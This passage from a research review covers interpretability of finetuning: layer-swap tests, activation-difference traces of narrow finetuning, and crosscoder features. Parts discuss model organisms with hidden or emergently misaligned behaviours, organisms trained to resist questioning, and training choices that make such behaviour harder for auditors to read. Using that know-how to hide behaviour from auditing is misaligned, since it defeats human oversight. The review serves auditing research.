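To compare kinds of finetuning, Zhou applied the test to seven models that other groups had built from Llama-3.1-8B, so the models don't differ in architecture. All seven received the same 1,400 prompts, which included factual questions, school mathematics, formatting instructions, conversation and safety tests. The cut was at layer 19 of 32.

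The interaction ranged from −0.535 logits for OpenMath2, which was finetuned on mathematics, to +2.202 for Tülu Final, a general assistant. It was also strongly positive for Meta's own assistant, for another assistant called Hermes-3, and for R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The next table gives results for narrower sets of prompts. (Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

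| Model | Prompts | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | Instructions and formatting | 1.018 | 2.070 | 1.053 |
| Tülu SFT | Instructions and formatting | 0.608 | 0.895 | 0.287 |
| Tülu DPO | Instructions and formatting | 1.065 | 2.196 | 1.131 |
| Tülu Final | Instructions and formatting | 1.041 | 2.407 | 1.365 |
| OpenMath2 | Instructions and formatting | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |
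| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |

OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits to the margin on mathematics prompts even when the early layers came from a model without the mathematics training. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already compute much of what the answer needs, and that finetuning mainly improved how the late layers use it. The assistants' late layers might instead need earlier layers to work out what kind of response the prompt calls for. Both explanations fit the results, but the test doesn't identify what information the activations carry.

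The assistants' dependence isn't limited to conversational prompts. On mathematics, their average interaction was +1.670, compared with −0.154 for OpenMath2.

The three Tülu models are successive checkpoints of one training run, taken after supervised instruction tuning (SFT), after preference training (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. Zhou also scored all three at the same points in the text, where the base model and the final checkpoint first disagreed. The interaction was 0.419 after instruction tuning, 1.216 after preference training and 1.455 after reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2 it rose similarly, from 0.773 to 1.629 to 1.924.

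The SFT checkpoint was tested on tokens that the final model preferred, which could have lowered its score. But when Zhou instead used the points where the SFT checkpoint itself first disagreed with the base model, its interaction was still only 0.401. Most of the interaction in these two families therefore appeared after instruction tuning in the strict sense. Preference training alone might not produce it, though, because preference training started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

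OpenMath2 learned from worked solutions without preference training, so its closest counterpart is Tülu SFT rather than Tülu Final. On instruction and formatting prompts, OpenMath2 differs from Tülu SFT by 0.645 logits and from Tülu Final by 1.723.

Zhou also continued training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on plain code or biomedical text. On the 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model, so further training doesn't automatically make the late layers depend on the early ones. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.283. The training changed the model only slightly, reducing prediction loss in each domain by less than 5 per cent. A model that hardly changes will have an interaction near zero however its layers work together, so these controls provide little evidence about narrow finetuning with stronger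 effects.

### The same answers, requested in two ways

Released models differ in their data, training stages and amount of training. Zhou's controlled experiment removed these differences by training pairs of models to give identical answers in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. The prompt requested the format in ordinary words in one version and with an invented code, such as ::DAX::, in the other. The code had no meaning to the base model.

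Both versions used the same questions, answers, LoRA settings and number of updates, with 1,928 training examples each. Zhou trained three pairs from Qwen3-4B and three from Llama-3.1-8B, with a different random seed for each pair, and tested them on 468 held-out cases. Here $t^+$ was the first token of the required answer, and $t^-$ was the base model's preferred alternative when the prompt didn't specify a format.

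| Base model | Increase in $C$ with invented codes, by seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.053, 9.504, 4.134 | 5.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.094, 3.721, 6.727 | 4.181 |

Both versions used the requested format in at least 99.8 per cent of held-out cases, and their weights changed by similar amounts. The difference in $C$ therefore can't be due to one version failing to learn the task.

This result makes sense because the base model's early layers can already represent a request for JSON in ordinary words, and finetuned late layers can use that representation. The early layers have no such representation of an invented code, so finetuning has to link the code to the requested format somewhere. If it does so in the early layers, the finetuned late layers will work poorly without those changes. But the result wasn't guaranteed, because LoRA could also change the late layers, and the link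 could have formed entirely there.

The experiment varies how the model learns to recognise a request but not how broad the data are, because both versions use the same questions and four formats. Invented codes also don't always make $C$ positive. In Llama, $C$ was still negative in two of the three models trained with codes, although it was higher than in the matching models trained with ordinary words.

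### How far to trust the measurement

Mismatched parts in a hybrid of two models could produce strange results for reasons unrelated to finetuning, so Zhou ran several checks. Putting a model's own activations back at the cut reproduced its logits exactly. Correcting for a possible rotation between the two models' activations barely changed the average interaction, which was 1.615 instead of 1.609. The interaction was positive wherever Zhou placed the cut, from 40 per cent of the network's depth to the last layer, and it grew smoothly as Zhou gradually moved the activations from the base model's values to the finetuned model's. Scrambled changes of the same size gave an interaction 0.31 times as large, so the direction of the change matters, though generic disturbance may also contribute.

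The interaction also varied with the token measured, and was only 56 per cent as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first. Between 31 and 60 per cent of first disagreements, depending on the model pair, were at the first token of the answer, where the choice may concern how to begin more than what to say. The choice of token at a disagreement can still affect whether the answer is correct. Zhou forced Meta's assistant to use either its own token or the base model's at a disagreement in a school mathematics problem, then let it continue normally. It solved 74.9 per cent of problems with its own token and 71.7 per cent with the base model's.

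OpenMath2's result is less certain over longer stretches of text. When Zhou scored eight tokens of a mathematics answer instead of one, OpenMath2's interaction was −4.67 with the finetuned model's output step but +1.81 with the base model's. For a single token, OpenMath2's late layers seem not to need its own early layers, but this may not hold for a whole solution.

A positive interaction could also have a simpler cause. Suppose that the finetuned late layers multiply every margin by $k$ and add a constant $c$, so that $Y(U,L_D) = kY(U,L_B) + c$. Then

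$$C = (k-1)\,[\,Y(U_D,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_B)\,]$$

The bracket averages 2.552 across the five families, so $k = 1.66$ would account for the whole interaction of 1.680. Late layers with this $k$ would make the model more confident in whatever the early layers favoured, whichever model the early layers came from.

Another of Zhou's results is consistent with this. On prompts that were mostly factual questions and school mathematics, running the finetuned late layers on base activations moved the margin by −1.176 logits, towards the base model's own token, while the interaction was still +1.812. Checking whether the interaction remains after adjusting for each model's confidence would help separate the two explanations.

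Zhou also gave the instruct models raw prompts without their usual chat format, because comparing activations requires identical tokens. The interaction might be larger or smaller in normal use.

Finally, the dependence is on activations and does not necessarily extend to text that one model writes and another reads. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B one another's written reasoning on addition problems. Reasoning from the final checkpoint led to more correct answers than reasoning from the earlier ones, but all three checkpoints used it about equally well.

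### Dependence within narrow finetuning

Narrow finetuning doesn't produce one pattern either. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to train three instruct models on 12 narrow tasks each. They then exchanged the key-value cache, which stores the information about earlier tokens that a model reads through attention as it writes. Their test separates processing the prompt from writing the answer, whereas Zhou's separates early layers from late ones.

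Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred to the original model when it used the finetuned model's cache, and mostly disappeared from the finetuned model when it used the original model's cache. Emergent misalignment followed a similar pattern. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but 4.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it used the finetuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Skills such as extracting records as JSON or converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation depended much less on the cache.

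What finetuning teaches may therefore matter more than how broad the data are. The late layers might depend little on changes in the earlier layers when a model learns a new skill, as with OpenMath2, and more when it learns a new way of responding. R1-Distill complicates this idea because it was trained on a reasoning model's outputs and still had a strongly positive interaction on Zhou's mixed prompts.

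The training settings also matter. Loos and Eberle found that finetuned models seemed to rely less on their own cache after full finetuning or LoRA with a higher learning rate, and that much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat format, which Zhou's raw prompts leave out. A study could attribute a difference in dependence to breadth only if it varied the range of subjects and kept these settings, the training stages and the form of the requests the same. Zhou's comparison of released models doesn't do this, and the invented-code experiment keeps the range of subjects fixed.

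## Why does narrow finetuning leave a readable trace, and does the trace survive broader training?

After narrow finetuning, researchers can often read the subject of the training data from the mean activation difference, even when they measure it on unrelated text. This trace probably arises because narrow finetuning data don't penalize a model for applying what it learns to unrelated text. If every training document is about cakes, representing baking all the time helps the model predict those documents, and the data include no other text where it would make predictions worse. The trace weakens quickly when researchers add ordinary text to the data. The same readout shows only a faint trace after domain finetuning and almost none after instruction tuning, though the instruction-tuning test was poorly suited to detecting one. A model can also lose much of its trace while keeping its bad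 behaviour.

### Why a constant signal lowers the loss

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) takes the mean activation difference on unrelated web text and either converts it into a list of tokens or steers the model with it, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. After narrow finetuning, the tokens or steered text usually indicate the subject of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains this as a form of overfitting. All the finetuning samples share some meaning, so the model can reduce its loss by encoding that meaning whatever the input.

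A rough calculation shows when this pays. Suppose that shifting every activation towards baking lowers the loss by $a$ per token on cake documents and raises it by $b$ per token on other text. If cake documents make up a share $p$ of the training tokens, the shift changes the average loss by

$$\Delta = -pa + (1-p)b$$

If the training data contain only cake documents, $p = 1$ and the change is $-a$, so the shift helps no matter how much harm it would do on other text. Once the data include other text, the model can do better by shifting its activations only on texts about baking, which keeps the benefit and avoids the harm. Training on cake documents alone does not favor this more selective solution.

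"Overfitting" usually means that a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same kind. Here, the model is expected to do worse on other kinds of text. This is closer to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network learned before, and the researchers make this connection too.

### Undoing the change in one direction

If the explanation is right, the direction of the mean activation difference should help the finetuned model on cake documents and harm it on ordinary text. To test this, the researchers ran the original and finetuned models side by side on the same text. At the middle layer they replaced one component of the finetuned activation $h_f$ with the same component of the original activation $h_o$:

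$$\tilde h_f = P h_o + (I-P)\,h_f, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ is a projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$ and discards the rest.

With two numbers per activation, suppose that $\bar\delta = (1, 1)$. Then $P$ replaces both numbers of a vector with their average. For one token, let the original activation be (1, 3) and the finetuned one (4, 2). The projections are (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the part of the finetuned activation at right angles to $\bar\delta$ is (4, 2) − (3, 3) = (1, −1). The new activation is

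$$(2, 2) + (1, -1) = (3, 1)$$

Its two numbers add up to 4, as in the original activation, and the first is 2 more than the second, as in the finetuned activation.

The researchers made this replacement at every token position, ran the later layers and measured the change in loss. They tested Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, averaging over three false facts and using mean differences from several positions. The loss on the finetuning documents rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary web text fell in Qwen and Llama, so these models predicted it better without the change.

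Replacing part of an activation along any direction can disrupt a network, so the test needed a baseline. The researchers ran the original model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the other. They used these differences because a random vector might point in a direction that the later layers hardly use, which would make the comparison too easy. Replacing activations along 64 such differences had an average effect close to zero in most cases.

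Gemma was the exception. Its loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but only about as much as with the random differences. The researchers suggest that finetuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the original model's value along any direction was disruptive. The effect on the finetuning documents was still well above the baseline. The Gemma result therefore supports the claim that the direction helps on cake documents but leaves open whether it harms other text.

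These results fit the overfitting explanation, but also a weaker one. Undoing any useful part of finetuning should raise the loss on the finetuning data, and if finetuning made the model slightly worse at web text in general, undoing part of it should lower the loss there. The random differences don't control for this, because they come from the original model alone and need not lie in directions that finetuning changed. A stricter comparison would use a direction in which the two models differ just as much, but where the difference varies from text to text.

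The replacement also removes more than the constant signal. Rearranging the formula gives $\tilde h_f = h_f - P\,\delta(x)$, so the replacement removes each text's own difference along $\bar\delta$. In the example, it would remove all of a text's (3, 3) difference, although only (1, 1) is shared by all texts. Subtracting $\bar\delta$ from every activation would test the constant part alone.

### Adding ordinary text to the data

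Changing the training data is a more direct test, since the data are the supposed cause. The cake study mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of general web text, in ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. The researchers trained the same three small models on each mixture, again with three false facts.

Adding just 4,000 web texts greatly reduced the trace. At a 1:1 ratio of finetuning documents to web texts, a language-model agent that had to name the finetuning objective no longer averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, with or without ADL's results. A grade of 2 means that it identified the rough topic. At 1:2, steering with the mean difference produced text hardly closer to the finetuning documents than ordinary answers, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen.

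The trace drops sharply at 1:0.1, even though cake documents still make up 10/11 of the data if the texts are about equally long. By the formula above, a constant shift would still lower the average loss unless it raised the loss on web text by more than ten times as much as it lowered the loss on cake documents. The drop more likely occurs because a small amount of other text is enough to teach the model to shift its activations selectively.

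The added text and the text used to measure the trace both come from the web, so a model could learn to suppress the baking signal on web pages but still show it in conversations or code. Measuring the mixed models on several other kinds of text would show whether mixing removes the trace or only suppresses it on web text.

Mixing also affected how well the models learned the false facts. The researchers scored this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model compares a true account with the false one. In Llama, the trace fell to baseline at 1:0.1, but the model also lost some of its acceptance of the false facts, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. Learning fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so they are better evidence that a model can learn a fact without a strong trace.

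The replacement test is further evidence that a trace can remain even when it is unreadable. In models trained on a 1:2 mix of finetuning documents and web text, undoing the change along the mean difference still raised the loss on finetuning documents about half as much as in the unmixed models, even though steering had almost stopped working. This may overstate how much of the trace remained, because the mixed models trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the original, which makes any replacement more disruptive. The replacement now also raised the loss slightly on ordinary text. The researchers expected this because the mean difference of a mixed model also includes what it learned from web text.

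### Fewer samples, full finetuning and blocked directions

Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace. When the researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents about cakes and about the Kansas vote, the model's acceptance of the false facts declined too. Mixing involved the same tradeoff in Llama.

LoRA's restriction on how the weights can change does not cause the trace. Most of the organisms had been trained with LoRA, but when the researchers repeated the training with full finetuning on three models and three false facts, the trace was slightly stronger. In Gemma it was so strong that they could read relevant tokens from the finetuned model's average activation without subtracting the original model's.

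They also tried to prevent the trace with concept ablation finetuning, which removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training. At each step they subtracted the part of the middle-layer activation that lay in the space spanned by the five mean differences, one for each of the first five token positions. The trace weakened somewhat but remained substantial, and the agent's performance worsened in only one of three models.

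The overfitting explanation suggests why blocking five directions in one layer worked poorly. A constant signal about cakes still lowers the training loss, and the model can carry it in more than a thousand other directions in that layer, or in any other layer. Adding ordinary text to the training data removes the advantage of a constant signal.

### Models adapted to a whole field

The researchers also applied ADL to the biomedical, food and remote sensing models, all versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, to see whether the trace appears outside purpose-built model organisms. The trace was almost absent from the token lists and faint in the steered text.

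The trace was still partly usable. An agent that saw the ADL results but could not query the models described their training better than an agent that could send them 50 prompts but had no ADL results. Strangely, the advantage disappeared when the agent with ADL could also send five prompts. In its transcripts, it often mentioned the right subject at first and then got distracted. For instance, it would describe an image in words and ask both models to describe it back, and the two answers were similar.

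The agents could send only text, which made it harder for them to investigate models trained on pictures. A simple text prompt would have helped. When the researchers wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching an image, the original model usually refused, while the finetuned models often described something like their training images.

The domain data were less self-similar than the false-fact documents, so the faint trace is consistent with the idea that broader data weakens it. But these models, unlike the other organisms, also process images, and ADL measured them only on text, so it would not have detected a signal that appears mainly when the model processes a picture.

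### Why the instruction-tuning test found nothing

The researchers then compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The grading of the tokens suggested a trace only for Qwen, and steering did not bring any model's answers clearly closer to chat data. At Qwen's second token position, a grader model marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant to chat training, all generic phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of". It marked none at the other positions.

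The grader judged 20 tokens at each position, so seven is 35 per cent. The study scores each model by its best position, and the narrowly finetuned organisms scored between 20 and 80 per cent, so the Qwen pair falls within their range. The researchers reasonably doubt that these phrases mean much, but the case shows how much the score depends on what a grader accepts as relevant.

The grader had little specific information for recognizing signs of instruction tuning. It received a general account of how post-training produces a helpful and careful assistant, whereas for the cake model it received a list of specific claims about oven temperatures, frozen butter and vanilla. It was also instructed, "Don't regard general chat-like tokens as relevant to the finetune", with "user" as the example. This rule applied even to models described as finetuned on chat. Tokens such as "user" or "assistant"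 are among the most likely signs of chat training, so the grader would have rejected much of the evidence it was meant to find.

The steering test had a different weakness. ADL steers the finetuned model on chat prompts and checks whether its answers move closer to the finetuning data. An instruct model already gives chat answers to chat prompts, so steering had little room to make them more like chat data. The comparison also used the Tülu 3 data as a stand-in for the actual finetuning data. A better test would add the mean difference to the base model and check whether it starts to behave like an assistant.

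Other choices in the comparison may have hidden a real difference. It used only the middle layer, but instruction tuning tends to change the last layers most, and ADL's token lists for the false-fact models became more relevant in later layers. It also used the first five tokens of web pages without a chat format, so the model had no request to respond to. Finally, it averaged over many texts, which cancels changes that point in different directions for different texts.

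The cake study concludes that the readable traces seem specific to narrow finetuning. The evidence supports this for traces that reveal a subject, since general instruction data have no single subject. But Zhao and colleagues found sizeable shifts in the average late-layer activations of instruction-tuned models, so the mean difference exists even where ADL cannot turn it into something recognisable.

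A useful control would give the grader an equally vague description of the cake model, such as "trained on articles that give practical information". If the grader then stopped counting the cake tokens as relevant, much of the gap between narrow and broad finetuning would come from the scoring.

### A narrow trace on top of post-training

An auditor may have the base model and a finetuned assistant but not the instruct model in between. The mean difference is then the sum of the change from post-training and the change from narrow finetuning.

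The researchers tested this on five false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The tokens were somewhat less relevant and steering had a somewhat weaker effect than when they compared the finetuned model with the instruct model, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. The agent could still find the planted subject even though the comparison now included all the changes from ordinary post-training.

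The researchers infer that narrow finetuning leaves a disproportionately strong mark, which completely overpowers the signal from chat training. The result doesn't require this conclusion. If ADL can't read the post-training part of the vector on its own, that part may add mostly generic tokens to the sum, and the words about cakes would stand out even if the part from narrow finetuning were shorter. Comparing the lengths of the two parts would settle this. The narrow training also came last in these models, so the test doesn't show whether a trace would survive if a developer trained on the cake documents first and post-trained the model afterwards.

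### Misbehaviour can outlast the trace

A trace would be more useful to auditors if its strength indicated how badly a model behaves. Models with emergent misalignment can be used to test whether it does. The cake study retrained such models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, either with the harmful data alone or with unrelated conversations added.

The added conversations weakened the trace without removing it, and the agent with ADL still did better than the agent without ADL that could send 50 prompts. Misbehaviour, measured as the share of a model's coherent answers that received a very low alignment score, changed much less. Adding the conversations reduced this share slightly for some subjects, but it differed far more between subjects than between models trained on the same subject with and without the conversations. The share was highest for financial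 advice and lowest for medical advice.

The strength of a trace is therefore a poor measure of how a model behaves. ADL mostly reveals what the training data were about, and a model can give reckless financial advice without representing finance while processing every web page. A weak trace should not reassure an auditor. Researchers building model organisms can reduce the artificial signal and still have misbehaviour to study. The result also makes it less likely that emergent misalignment is just a side effect of training only on harmful examples.

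This doesn't always work. When Llama was finetuned on false facts, mixing weakened the planted belief along with the trace. What a model retains after mixing seems to depend on the model and on what it was meant to learn.

### The search for more realistic organisms

Several studies from 2026 examine how the construction of a model organism affects how easy it is to audit. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, reports that the training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. Many of its models also readily revealed their hidden behaviour when asked. This weakness is unrealistic and unrelated to activations, and the researchers trained the models further to resist such questioning.

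In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared training methods while keeping the strength of the behaviour nearly constant. Without this control, a model's internals might be easier to interpret because it had learned the behaviour more strongly. They trained three harmless behaviours into OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of their seven methods finetuned a finished model on conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, using each type of data both alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data.

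For the seventh method, they repeated OLMo's own preference training with the behaviour worked into part of its data, so the model learned the behaviour alongside everything else in ordinary post-training. They adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of this integrated version's.

The integrated models were often harder to read than the others across methods that included steering with activation differences and the logit lens. The overfitting explanation predicts this, because the planted behaviour was only one part of a varied dataset. The difference between the integrated model and its starting point presumably also includes the effects of the rest of preference training, which could obscure the behaviour. But the base-to-assistant comparison above suggests that extra post-training alone does not hide a strong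 narrow trace.

Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of the remaining methods was not consistent across behaviours, models or reading methods. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data is therefore not a reliable way to remove the trace, although it nearly did so in the cake study. However, the two studies measured different things. Szablewski and colleagues took activation differences from conversations and did not filter out those about food or the military. A model that favours Italian food might properly represent it in a conversation about food.

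They also made organisms by distillation, training a fresh model of the other architecture on conversations written by an organism. These students also learned through ordinary supervised finetuning on conversations, but they were generally much harder to read, so this kind of finetuning does not by itself guarantee a readable trace. All the models in the study have only about 1 billion parameters, and a larger model may store a planted behaviour differently.

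Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a realistic organism should show the planted behaviour while keeping the original model's knowledge, conversational ability and a similar style of reasoning. Its activations should also not reveal the behaviour. They measure this last requirement with an ADL score, where 100 per cent means that none of the tokens ADL reads reveal the finetuning objective. The cake models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on synthetic documents scored about 75 to 78 per cent, which presumably means that roughly a quarter of the tokens revealed the objective.

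The two groups give conflicting advice on mixing. The cake study recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, partly because some organisms trained on conversations mixed with chat data lost conversational quality and reasoned less like the original model. Those organisms came from Szablewski and colleagues, who discovered after their experiments that their chat data contained many duplicates, so some of the damage may come from repetition rather than mixing. Still, mixing can weaken the trace while making an organism less realistic in other ways.

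Wang and colleagues instead recommend preference training over supervised finetuning, followed by merging the finetuned weights back towards the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_o + q\,W_f$$

Setting $q = 1$ leaves the organism unchanged, and setting $q = 0$ restores the original model. For LoRA, merging multiplies the trained addition by $q$, giving $W_o + qBA$. Merging reportedly better preserves a model's abilities and the naturalness of its outputs.

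Merging in particular may not hide the trace. For small weight changes, multiplying the change by $q$ multiplies the mean activation difference by about $q$ and leaves its direction the same. ADL rescales the difference to a standard length before converting it to tokens, so it could produce nearly the same tokens for the merged model. Measuring ADL scores at several values of $q$ would show how far this approximation holds.

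Realistic organisms also may not always be harder to read. Across 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of the original's abilities. Its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.61 with conversational quality. The 19 models cover only three behaviours and share one base model, so they are not independent cases. Still, the result contrasts with that for the integrated models, which were meant to be more realistic and were often harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues aimed for realism in how a model acquires a behaviour, while Wang and colleagues judged the realism of the resulting model, and an organism can be realistic in one respect but not the other.

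## How do learned feature dictionaries find what finetuning added?

A feature dictionary splits a model's activations into thousands of separate directions, so researchers can look for the few that one model uses and the other doesn't. It can also separate changes that cancel out in the mean activation difference. The standard method, the crosscoder, has produced a readable list of features that distinguish a chat model from its base model, but only after researchers corrected a flaw in its training. It misses much of what narrow finetuning does. A variant designed for that case does better, but its published tests don't include a broad change.

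### One code, two sets of directions

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that concepts have overlapping directions, which causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions from a single model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each learned feature is called a latent, and its activation is the weight of its direction in the sum.

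Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to do this for two models together. For a text $x$, an encoder reads both models' activations and computes one activation $f_j(x) \geq 0$ for each latent $j$. The decoder has a separate direction for each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

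The vectors $b$ are constant offsets. Training makes both reconstructions accurate while limiting how many latents are active. The original version did this with an L1 penalty, which adds to the reconstruction error

$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction has no use and should shrink to zero. One can therefore sort the latents by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

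$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

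Researchers trained crosscoders on middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation vector, with about 100 active per token. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were classified as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared. Most of those classified as chat-only were not actually specific to the chat model.

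### How the L1 penalty creates false discoveries

One artifact is complete shrinkage. Consider a single concept whose latent has an activation of 1, and suppose that the concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty weight of 1, training picks the direction length $y$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2 + y$$

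where $s$ is the true length. The answer is $y = s - 1$, so the learned lengths are 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent counts as purely chat-only, although the concept was half as strong in the base model.

The form of the penalty makes this more likely. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, which shrinks the base direction less strongly as it gets shorter. The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths, so it shrinks that direction equally strongly at any length above zero. This helps separate latents that belong to only one model, but it also removes weak directions that the base model uses.

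The other artifact is latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models represent is split between a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose that both models represent apologies with the same direction of length 1. The concept is active in both models on letters of complaint, only in the chat model on harmful requests, and only in the base model on film dialogue. The clearest dictionary would have a shared latent for the letters, a chat-only latent for the requests and a base-only latent for the dialogue. But a chat-only latent for letters and requests and a base-only latent for letters and dialogue would do equally well in training. On a letter, the shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and the two separate latents add 1 each, for the same total. The second solution also leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. Its chat-only latent would make the concept look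 new even on the letters, where the base model has it too.

### Checking a latent against the other model

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It finds the multiple of a chat-only latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

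They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, the researchers fit the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, which is the part it fails to reconstruct. In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains the missing vector of length 1. The chat model's error, calculated with this latent left out of the reconstruction, contains a vector of length 2, so the error ratio is 0.5. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent adds the concept to the base model's reconstruction. If half of the chat-only latent's activations are on letters, the reconstruction ratio is also 0.5. The researchers call a latent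 chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

The L1 dictionary also contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two directions were mostly active in different contexts, so finetuning may have changed when the model uses some concepts without changing their directions.

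The remedy is BatchTopK, a training rule that limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the others to zero. Nothing penalises the length of a direction, so weak directions can remain. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept in two, because that would take up two of the limited active places instead of one.

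The next table compares the two rules on five pairs of models. It counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Finetuned model compared with its original | L1: finetuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: finetuned-only latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
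| Medical version of Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B with further reinforcement learning for reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK greatly reduces false discoveries in the chat models. In the last two rows, it has no false discoveries only because it reports no finetuned-only latents. In the medical model, Latent Scaling identified 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, but none of them met the length criterion.

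The length criterion is also strict for the chat models. In Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2, but only 134 were classed as chat-only. The "shared" class also includes latents that changed, because vectors of equal length can point in different directions. Only 61 per cent of Gemma's shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

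To interpret the BatchTopK latents, the researchers read texts that activated each one at five levels of strength, from weak to near its maximum, and then wrote new examples to test their interpretations. They describe these 15 latents:

| What activates the latent | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 27% |
| Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 32% |
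| Sensitive content in general | 48% |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 54% |
| A refusal that the model has just given | 97% |
| Questions about personal experiences and feelings | 28% |
| False claims by the user (two latents) | 16% and 48% |
| A request that leaves out necessary information | 25% |
| Information that the model has no access to | 39% |
| Requests to rewrite a text | 59% |
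| Requests for a summary | 50% |
| Requests for detail | 93% |
| The length of answer requested | 40% |
| Jokes | 68% |

About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers.

Some latents make fine distinctions. The personal-questions latent activated at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 on "When are people scared?". The stereotypes latent did not respond to a question about building a bomb but responded strongly to a remark about disliking French people. The list is a selection of clear cases, but an automated test found the BatchTopK latents about equally interpretable regardless of how specific they were to the chat model.

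Most of these latents concern the kind of request the model has received and the kind of answer it should give, which fits instruction tuning well. This does not settle whether so many separate latents could still serve a common aim. Their number also depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

### How much of the change the latents account for

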